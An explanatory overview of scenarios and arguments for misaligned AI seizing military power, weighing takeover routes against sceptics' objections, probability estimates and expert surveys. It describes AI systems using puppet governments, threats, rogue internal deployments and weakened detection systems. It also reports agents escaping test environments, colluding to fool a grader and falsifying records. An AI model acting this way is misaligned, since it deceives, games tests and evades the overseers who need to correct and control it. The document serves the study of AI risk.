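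*AI 2027* places the loss of human control at the end of 2027, before the third step. By then Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people might still manage to switch it off. Weapons and factories later remove that risk. This route requires weapons that work without crews and AI systems with authority over enough of them. It depends most on people continuing to trust a system they cannot check, a failure that begins with the vote. If the evidence against Agent-4 had been conclusive, Agent-5 would probably never have gained access to the generals.

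The factories make this a mixture of the first two routes, and they also let the AI systems do without people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, a misaligned AI system could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the zones' output of robots doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by the middle of 2030. Steckler puts the US military at over two million troops, so a tenth of the new robots would outnumber it. The co-authors think growth could be even faster, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The car factory comparison is weak evidence, since a car factory doesn't produce its own machine tools or electricity.

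The agreement of 2029 means that rival AI systems no longer keep each other in check, a safeguard many people would count on. The American and Chinese systems have different aims, but they would rather share the world than fight over it. In the story, they solve the problem of trusting each other by jointly designing a successor that embodies their compromise and gradually replacing themselves with it. The co-authors say that nobody could build such a successor today. The plan is also open to an objection in principle, because if one AI system could reliably verify another's aims, people might be able to use the same technique to check both, unless the systems kept it to themselves.

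### Why armies might have no choice

In *AI 2027*, AI gains military power because the generals believe a lie. Cotra explained how AI could gain it without one in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and she thinks governments will similarly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already need it to repair software flaws as fast as other AI systems can find them. She argues that every country's military would eventually depend completely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

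On this account, even generals who distrust their own AI might use it, because the alternative would be to leave the country undefended. Cotra adds that developers will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and that the training could easily give the systems reasons to undermine human control. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, as in *AI 2027*, even if their aims differed.

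Steckler quotes a later post in which Cotra describes how this could begin inside an AI company. As people hand over more of their work, a "rogue swarm" of AI agents comes to control the company's operations and the development of its future systems. By that point, governments and militaries may depend entirely on those systems, so the agents would not have to attack an army whose software they had already shaped.

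Nobody knows how quickly armies would become so dependent on AI. Scharre said in an 80,000 Hours interview that he expects the shift to machine control to take decades.

### Armies that do not resist

An AI system could deter an army from attacking instead of having to defeat it. Karnofsky compares a well-armed AI headquarters to the many small countries that larger ones hesitate to attack. The system would need enough destructive power to make an attack frightening. It would also help if people were unsure about its intentions, so that leaving it alone seemed reasonable. Delay would favour the AI system because it would keep growing.

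With persuasion, the system has to influence far fewer people. Karnofsky imagines threats against political leaders and the heads of AI companies, as well as sincere offers to treat people better later if they help now. In the forum discussion about robotic infrastructure, a participant expects an AI system to rule through human puppets, because an open takeover would be unpopular everywhere. The method would have to suit the country, for example a secret adviser to the ruler in North Korea and a puppet government in the United States. It would also take time, and meanwhile other AI systems might take over other countries.

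In Steckler's version, leaders order their forces to stand down, so the takeover depends on whether the forces obey. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a weaker safeguard against this order than against an order to shoot. An order to stay in barracks is rarely obviously illegal, and a unit that disobeys it has to start fighting on its own initiative, without knowing whether anyone else will join. Human plotters benefit from the same hesitation. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that past coups have succeeded with excellent timing and very few military resources.

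In the *AI 2027* scenario, everyone knows by late 2029 that the AI systems would win a war, yet the systems do nothing hostile for months. People trust them more with each peaceful week, and most conclude that the alignment problem has been solved.

### What changed after 2022

In Karnofsky's account, AI systems mostly have to arm themselves, and people would stop them if they understood what the systems were doing. In *AI 2027* and in Cotra's posts, governments that fear a rival pay for the weapons, connect them to AI and remove the people who might object.

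The earlier and later scenarios differ in emphasis. Karnofsky already expected people to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons, and thought AI systems with enough drones could fairly easily defend a piece of territory, but this was one possibility among several in an appendix. In August 2026 Omar Khursheed and TurnTrout, the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner, made it the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*. Steckler treats their post as a summary of the field.

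One likely reason is that armies had started to use AI on a large scale, in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Another is that writers stopped assuming AI would be overwhelmingly powerful. Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that the classic arguments assumed AI systems could take over very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI system has to weigh what it could gain against the risk of failing, so it has good reason to wait for people to give it access.

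*AI 2027* only partly fits this explanation, because Agent-5 is already far more intelligent than humans when it enters the military. It accepts the handover because that is safer than a fight. Even so, the later scenarios depend less on what the AI system can do and more on governments making a series of bad decisions, which they could avoid.

### Counting the people who can refuse

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) treats an army as a network to explain what it gives up when it automates. Officers at each level break an order, such as one to capture an island, into smaller orders, until somebody steers a ship or fires at a target. The army can act together only because people nearly always obey. But they have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so a bad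 order from the top can be stopped on the way down.

Stefan Torges argues that perfectly loyal machines would remove this protection one layer at a time. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. A drone mothership could receive an order to suppress the air defences in an area and decide what each drone should do, replacing the officer who used to coordinate them. Torges sees no reason in principle why machines would replace only the lower ranks.

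A small imaginary army shows the effect. A general commands four colonels, each colonel commands four captains, and each captain commands four soldiers with one weapon each:

- 1 general
  - 4 colonels
    - 16 captains
      - 64 soldiers and 64 weapons

The general decides to seize parliament and needs 32 weapons, half the total. Before machines replace anyone, he has to win over 42 people: 32 soldiers, the 8 captains above them and 2 colonels. The table shows what happens as obedient machines replace people from the bottom up. A node is any person or machine that receives orders and carries them out or passes them on.

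| Machines have replaced | People the general must win over | Fewest nodes that control half the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 | 32 soldiers |
| Soldiers | 10 | 8 captains |
| Soldiers and captains | 2 | 2 colonels |
| Soldiers, captains and colonels | 0 | 1 general |

In the last row, the general is a single point of failure. The risk rises long before that because, according to Torges, it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Replacing the soldiers with machines is enough to remove 32 of the 42 possible refusals in this army, even though every officer keeps his job and the government could truthfully say that humans are in command.

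The table may make partial automation look too safe, because it counts each machine separately. If all 64 weapons run the same software, one corrupted update could compromise them all while 16 captains are still at their posts. On the other hand, the table exaggerates how much protection the soldiers gave. Many soldiers obey orders they ought to refuse, and Torges says armies want independent judgement only in very narrow circumstances. Still, the general can't know in advance who will refuse, which may be enough to deter him.

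Torges also assumes that the machines have no judgement of their own, although one safeguard he proposes is to have them refuse certain orders. He thinks armies may create a single point of failure without anyone wanting one, by automating to save money or keep up with a rival.

### A hacker, a general or the machine itself

Torges names three kinds of attacker who could exploit such a network. A foreign hacker could break into a few important nodes and turn their part of the force against the rest. A commander who already controls those nodes could order the same attack. A misaligned AI system might itself be one of the nodes and so would not need to break in.

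The hacker needs the imaginary army's machines to accept a false order, the general needs them to obey a real one, and the misaligned system needs them to obey its own orders. Suppose copies of one AI model do the work of all four colonels. The general is still at the top, and the table shows him in control of everything. But if the model is misaligned and its copies act together, they control all 64 weapons whatever he orders. The AI system at the headquarters of the hypothetical drone swarm would be in the same position.

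Forethought's study *AI-Enabled Coups* examines the commander's case in more detail. Its authors, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company could train a system to look lawful while it served one person. An army might then buy it without knowing.
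- **Exclusive access.** A small group could have far better AI than everyone else for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin (2025) interviewed Davidson about three forms that a seizure of power might take. These closely match the routes to an AI takeover. In a military coup, the plotters take control of existing forces. In what Davidson calls "self-built hard power", a private group develops its own AI-controlled armed forces. In autocratisation, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. This resembles the takeover route in which armies never resist because they never have a clear moment to do so.

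Cotra's main worry in *Could a company overpower nations?* is a private group of this kind. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerated AI research, that gap could become a huge difference in capability. A company with such a lead could threaten the government in two ways, even if its AI was not misaligned. The police and the military might depend on the company's AI to protect them, including from the company itself. Cotra thinks that if the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

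*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* considers a plotter who holds no military command. It takes up Forethought's argument that someone with very advanced hacking tools could disable some autonomous military systems and seize others at the same time, turning a constitutional crisis into the collapse of democratic institutions. The essay applies this argument to Mythos, a model that Anthropic makes available only to approved organisations. The argument also assumes that armies have already widely deployed fully autonomous systems, but most military drones in 2026 still need a pilot.

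A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's discussion of Forethought's study points out that a plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for him. He can't have many people supervise those systems, because most people would oppose the plot. If a general replaced all the soldiers and officers likely to refuse him with machines, he would also remove anyone who might notice that the machines were not under his control.

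## Why many experts think a takeover is further off, and the replies

In *AI 2027*, an AI system defeats humanity about three years after the first clear signs that it is misaligned. Many people who know armies or factories well think a real takeover would take far longer, if it could happen at all. Steckler collects most of their reasons, but some of the best evidence for and against them comes from other sources.

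### An AI system would have to want power

Steckler first argues that an AI system able to overthrow a government might have no reason to. Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Even a misaligned system would rebel only if it expected to gain from it. A system with modest aims may do better by not rebelling unless takeover is very easy, and Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* drops the assumption that it is.

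In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to take a cybersecurity test alone got out of their test environments and began working together. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes what she learned as one of the independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

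Most of the attackers were looking for information about the program that marked the test, so that they could fool it, rather than stealing the answers as she had expected. None of this was an attempt to rule anyone. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something, the joint projects outlasted the agents that worked on them, and agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

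One reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right name for this. The reader suggested that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to coordinate, hide information and influence whoever is judging it. That is Bostrom's argument on a small scale, and it is awkward for Zador and LeCun, because nobody had asked the agents to conspire. Still, the agents' aims seem to have ended with the test, and cheating to pass a test falls short of planning over years.

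Cotra thinks the distance is shrinking fast. In August she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical known case six months earlier, in which a single agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. The takeover route she had in mind goes through the AI company first. After another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company, which she calls a rogue deployment. They could draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She expected the leading agents to be capable of setting up such a group within six months, by about February 2027. Her forecast was about that capability, though some readers took it for a forecast of a takeover in six months.

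Steckler agrees that such incidents deserve serious concern, and he concedes that some people who predict a takeover were right about what the early losses of control would look like. He doesn't think this makes the rest of their prediction likely. The incidents so far have all happened on computers, and he thinks getting from there to defeating an army is the hard part.

The two of them are measuring different kinds of progress toward a takeover. Cotra's "50%" is about how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. An AI system could reach 100% on that scale without controlling a single drone. The incident therefore weakens the argument from motive a lot but hardly affects the arguments about armies and factories.

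### Armies change slowly

The US military has about 750 bases in some 80 countries and territories, thousands of combat aircraft and hundreds of warships. Most of its equipment is guarded, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Drones would not have helped the agents much, because most still have pilots, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

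An AI system could not turn this arsenal on its owners until they had replaced much of it with machines that do not exist yet. Steckler doubts that they would replace it quickly. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019.

Two months before his essay on takeover, Steckler (2026) published a longer study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Both works give his own view, although for the study he also interviewed officers, drone makers and Ukrainian soldiers. He sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight kinds and considers which would remain in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

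| Barrier | Example | What total war would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition software for small onboard computers performs about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | For about a decade the Army paired attack helicopters with an ageing drone that the helicopter units saw as a liability | Commanders would cling to old methods at first, then drop them |
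| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Procedures would speed up |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an outdated surveillance drone | Resistance would be among the first things to go |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and minerals | Output would rise, but not for parts that the country cannot make |
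| Testing | The Navy cleared a helicopter drone for operations six years after its first flight | Tests would be quicker, with some minimum of reliability |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off installing AI software during fighting with Yemen's Houthis | Fitting new systems into a huge force would still be complicated |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Approval would be faster, but commanders would probably keep their authority for now |

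One of Steckler's examples doesn't involve AI. The Army spent twelve years replacing a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, thinks the problem goes deeper than delay. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information from data.
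2. A prediction is useful only together with good data and with judgement, meaning a decision about what matters and which risks are worth taking.
3. In business, stable institutions supply both. Companies share technical standards, obey the same laws and can agree on what counts as success.
4. War destroys these conditions. It is rare, the enemy lies, and even people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

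AI should therefore work best in the parts of an army that resemble an office, such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis, while fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible". Lindsay also expects armies that use more AI to depend more on people, who have to supply the data, repair the systems and decide what to do with the results.

His historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time anyone used it, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles whose behaviour the enemy could change on the day. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and programmers would have no time to fix it during the battle.

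Part of Lindsay's case is weaker now. In 2023 he could treat AI as a prediction machine that leaves judgement to people, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident decided which experiments were worth a sacrifice and divided up the work. His point about data has held up better, because even a more intelligent system has no records of a war that has never happened. An AI system attempting a takeover would have the same problem, since it would have to win such a war at the first attempt, against people who would start behaving in ways it had never seen.

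### Would rivalry speed them up?

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think armies will eventually give AI lethal authority, whether or not anyone wants this. They call a system that makes lethal decisions independently "empowered military AI" (Hill and Gerras 2024). They do not think armies can keep a human in the loop, because fast operations would overwhelm that person and lead to risky shortcuts. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

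Their other argument is about Russia and China, which both fear an American lead and will run short of soldiers as their working-age populations shrink. Authoritarian rulers also have a reason to prefer machines because they have to worry that their own armies might overthrow them. Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should lead in developing such systems and negotiate limits on them from a position of strength. They add that it may have to "enable the robot apocalypse" to avert it.

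The worry about disloyal soldiers is the most disturbing of these motives for anyone concerned about takeover, because a ruler who acted on it would deliberately remove the people who might refuse an order. But Hill and Gerras show that governments have motives to hurry, not that they can. Hill and Gerras themselves think it might take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars to find out that such systems cannot beat the best human experts. Their colleagues Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) are less eager. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, they examined a planning system called Donovan, found it poor at calculation and at reasoning about geography, and urged the Army to be "sober and methodical".

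American policy has since moved closer to Hill and Gerras's position. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a push by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to spread AI rapidly through the whole department, including commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, the Pentagon spent 18 months removing the barriers it could without a change in the law. Training people and building infrastructure is harder, and without that, AI will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

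How fast AI spreads depends mostly on whether it needs new hardware. Steckler's own study contains the best evidence that it can spread quickly, from an official at the agency that analyses satellite images. Image recognition raised the number of targets that Maven's users could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, all without changes to any aircraft.

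The argument that armies change slowly is strong against a scenario in which robots turn on their owners in the next few years, but much weaker against one in which AI shapes what human crews do. A helicopter may be offline, but its crew gets its targets from a headquarters that is online. The office work that Lindsay thinks is easiest to automate also includes the intelligence and logistics that every crewed weapon depends on.

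Counting the whole military also overstates the task. Torges and the Forethought researchers both argue that someone who wants to seize power needs a decisive share of the force, not all of it. The forces in and around the capital matter far more than a tank battalion in Poland. But an AI system would have one disadvantage compared with a general. Officers often sit out a coup because they expect to serve whoever wins, and they could hardly expect to serve an AI system that had openly overthrown the government. It would therefore need either a larger share of the force or a human figurehead to hide behind.

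### Factories and robots take time to build

An AI system that cannot use existing weapons could try to make its own, but it would need mines, parts, machine tools and electricity. Steckler expects that getting these would take a long time, and that people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

Most takeover scenarios are set in the United States, where building a robot army would be hard. Chinese drones have 90 per cent of the American commercial market. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit Chinese components in weapons. American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as those in Ukraine. The AI boom adds to the difficulty. An executive at a shipbuilding start-up told Steckler that companies building uncrewed ships compete with data centres for the same engines.

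The same executive asked what happens when a seagull flies into the air intake of a ship with no crew. On an ordinary ship, sailors clean up the mess and make repairs. People also have to repair the catapults that launch larger drones in Ukraine, which break after about twenty launches. An AI system operating without people would need machines to do thousands of such jobs, most of which are harder to automate than flying.

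Some evidence suggests that production can move quickly. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and now needs as little as two weeks. But SpektreWorks copied an Iranian design, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them. These cases show that governments can remove delays they created themselves, but shortages of batteries, minerals and simple chips are harder to fix, even when the need is urgent.

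A better reply is that an AI system would not have to build everything it needed before it took power. Factories, most of them in China, already make drones in enormous numbers. If people kept running the factories and power stations under the new government, because they had no choice or did not know who was giving the orders, robots could replace them gradually. The time needed to build a self-sufficient robot economy would then determine how long the AI system depended on people, not how long it took to seize power.

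### It is hard to kill or subdue everyone

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining three threats. It did not ask whether an AI system would want to kill everyone, and it did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if some people survived.

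- **Nuclear weapons** would not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- **Pathogens** were a plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
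- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately changing the climate, could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not do it. An AI system would have to arrange the production of far more powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale without international monitors catching it.

The team also concluded that an AI system could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after the people who supported it were dead.

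The study supports people who find takeover far-fetched, but less than they might expect, since it suggests a takeover would be very hard rather than impossible. The hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons but did not clearly hold up for the other two threats. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

It also addresses extinction rather than takeover. Cold Takes defines the defeat of humanity as an outcome in which people are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and the last two do not require extinction. Even if 12,000 nuclear warheads could not kill everyone, as RAND found, a credible threat to use fifty of them might make a government surrender. An AI system aiming to rule could also delay acquiring the fourth capability, the ability to operate without people, for as long as people kept working for it.

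Critics have added that extinction might come after a takeover, when an AI system would be in no hurry. It could order some people to kill others, as human governments have done in genocides with very simple technology, and isolated communities would have no outside help. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence that people would survive under AI rule, but it is less fair as a criticism of RAND, whose researchers deliberately chose a narrow question and said so.

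Subduing billions of people would be hard even if none of them were killed. A ruler would need to know who is resisting and be able to reach them, in nearly 200 countries with different governments. But Lindsay's argument weakens the sceptics' case here, because a new ruler, human or not, would inherit the surveillance and censorship systems of authoritarian governments. Those systems are his main example of where he expects AI to be most effective, which is where institutions are strong and the state has plenty of data.

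### Many unlikely steps must all happen

Steckler grants that none of his obstacles is insurmountable by itself. His conclusion that a takeover is improbable depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that six things all have to happen:

1. A very capable AI system is misaligned.
2. Its developers do not notice, or do not stop it.
3. Armed forces let it direct their weapons.
4. The weapons work without people who could refuse.
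5. The rest of the armed forces fail to stop it.
6. It holds on to power afterwards.

If each of six steps has a 50 per cent chance and none affects the others, the chance of all six happening is only 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, which looks reassuring.

But some of the steps could have a common cause. AI systems might turn out to be far better than people at strategy and deception, which would make almost every item on the list more likely. A desperate war between great powers could do something similar for several of them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a cause. If it is present, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is absent, each has a 40 per cent chance. The average for every step is still 50 per cent:

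0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

The chance of all six is now much higher:

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.106 + 0.003 ≈ 0.11, or about 11 per cent.

The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Steps completed | Chance of getting this far, independent steps | Chance of getting this far, common cause | Chance of the latest step once the earlier ones have happened, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
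| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 68% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 15% | 77% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 13% | 83% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11% | 87% |

Each completed step makes it more likely that the common cause is present, which makes the next step more likely too. After five steps, the chance that the cause is present has risen from 20 to 94 per cent. Multiplying is still the right method, but each number has to be the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened, not its average chance.

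In this example, the same six average probabilities are compatible with a joint chance of 1.6 per cent or 11 per cent, so a list of steps with a probability for each is not enough to work out the chance of the whole. People ought to argue about how likely the common cause is, because about 97 per cent of the joint chance comes from the cases in which it is present. If that cause has a 10 per cent chance instead of 20, the joint chance falls to about 6 per cent.

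The calculation does not show that the chance of a takeover is 11 per cent, because all its inputs are invented. An AI system's misbehaviour at the first step could instead make the second and third steps less likely, by frightening its developers and the generals. The joint chance could then fall below 1.6 per cent.

The number of steps is also arbitrary. Splitting the same story into twelve steps and giving each a 50 per cent chance produces an estimate of 0.02 per cent, even though nothing about the world has changed. Alternative routes raise the estimate. Three independent routes with a 1.6 per cent chance each would give a 4.6 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Steckler himself describes three routes, although they share several obstacles and so are not independent.

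The calculation also leaves out time. If armed forces refuse to let AI direct their weapons in 2028, they can change their minds in 2035. A failed step only delays a takeover unless something rules that step out for good. Steckler may well be right that a takeover is improbable, and 11 per cent would still be improbable. But he can't establish that from the number of obstacles alone. He also has to show that no single development would remove most of them at once.

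### People would see warnings and react

If the physical changes take years, people will have years to notice them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says much more drastic action may well become justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than he saw when he wrote it. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in not acting too early, though many legislators probably hold a similar view. The Hugging Face incident was roughly this kind of evidence. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the investigators' findings started a discussion about whether to press lawmakers for faster work on ways to pace the development of the most advanced models.

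Cotra is not sure there will be another warning this clear. The agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were focused on the program that graded their test. Even so, the investigators discovered the attempts to falsify records, perhaps the most worrying finding, only on the second-to-last day of their work. Future agents might hide their tracks better, and AI companies might fix the visible problems without fixing the cause.

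People could use AI to monitor other AI systems. In one of her comparisons on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says auditors may soon need AI to detect fraud by other AI systems, and she finds this dependence precarious. A monitor trained in a similar way may share the faults of the system it watches.

Armed forces have a mixed record of heeding warnings. In one of the worst examples, from Steckler's Carnegie study, Army units knew that the Shadow drone worked badly with their Apache helicopters, and some left it behind when they deployed. But junior officers had few ways to pass criticism upwards, and superiors rewarded those who reported success. The programme ran until 2025, and the Army published papers praising the combination even after announcing that the programme would end. Steckler presents this stubbornness as a barrier to adopting AI, but it would be just as much of a barrier to abandoning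 an AI system that had started to worry its users.

In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff and 80 per cent to the budget of its operational testing office, whose job is to find such faults. US Central Command's response to the Minab school strike included using more AI. That may prevent another such strike, but it is not the pullback that people predict would follow a disaster.

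A government that takes a warning seriously still has to decide whether to stop if its rivals don't. Hill and Gerras want the United States to press ahead, partly because they think fear of falling behind will probably override any reservations in Russia and China. Warnings are most likely to work when they come before any army depends on the system and are public enough to reach rivals too. The Hugging Face incident met both conditions, but a fault inside a classified targeting system would probably meet neither.

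### Which of these reasons would last?

Some of these reasons are about how long a takeover would take, and others are about whether one could happen at all. Improvements in AI would also weaken some of them more than others.

| Reason | Time or possibility | Does it weaken as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system would have to want power | Possibility | Not automatically, but a system with a better chance of winning has more reason to try |
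| Armies change slowly | Time | Partly, because better software is more tempting but does not replace old equipment |
| Factories and robots take time | Time | Partly, because AI could speed up design and construction more easily than the supply of minerals |
| It is hard to kill or subdue everyone | Possibility, and more so for extinction than for takeover | Yes, especially for surveillance and control |
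| Many steps must all happen | Possibility within a given period | Yes, if greater capability makes several steps easier |
| People would see warnings and react | Possibility | Yes, unless monitoring improves as fast as concealment |

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the arguments that rely on AI's limitations have weakened the most since 2021. The best reason now to think a takeover is further off than a wrong strike or a flash war is that armies and factories move slowly. This is good evidence that a takeover would be delayed by years and possibly decades, at least if it required large numbers of autonomous weapons, but it is no evidence that one will never happen. Whether one could ever happen depends much more on whether very capable systems turn out to be misaligned and whether people notice in time.

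The delay also depends partly on policy. In October Steckler cited the military's slowness as a reason not to expect a takeover, but in August he had advised the Pentagon to buy, build and adopt AI much faster so that it would not fall behind China. The two positions are compatible, because he also wanted the Pentagon to keep rigorous testing, human authority over the use of force and clear accountability. Those safeguards are slower and less popular than buying drones, and a government in a hurry could easily follow his advice on speed and ignore the rest.

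## Estimates of probability and timing, 2016 to 2026

The 11 per cent in the six-step worked example came from invented inputs. Several groups have asked people who study AI for their own estimates. Almost all of these estimates are about extinction or a permanent loss of human power, whatever the cause, so they are only indirect evidence about AI systems seizing armies.

### Surveys of AI researchers

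AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). In 2016 the extremely bad outcomes received 5 per cent, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2 per cent from a similar question that another team put to 296 researchers in 2019.

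Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was again 5 per cent. They also asked most respondents one of three versions of a question about how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

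| Cause in the question | Period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | Any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The version of the question about control comes closest to AI takeover. Respondents rated loss of control likelier than all the ways AI advances could end human rule combined, even though it is only one of them. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

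Answers varied much more between respondents than between versions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent for the version with 1,321 respondents. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. In the journal version of the article, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a skewed sample less likely. A more serious problem is that the respondents know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting, and few can know much about armies. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on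 whether the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent thought only one was less likely than not: "take actions to attain power," which bears directly on takeover. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents conspired to fool a test, happened three years after the survey.

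### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the question into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Readers can therefore dispute a specific premise, which they can't do with a survey answer of 5 per cent that comes without any reasoning.

| By 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance of getting this far |
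|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
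| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk from 5 per cent, the figure usually cited, to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The estimate ranged from about 1 per cent with optimistic inputs to about 40 per cent with pessimistic ones, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

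Each of these chances requires the person estimating to imagine the earlier steps as having already happened, which Carlsmith warned is hard to do.

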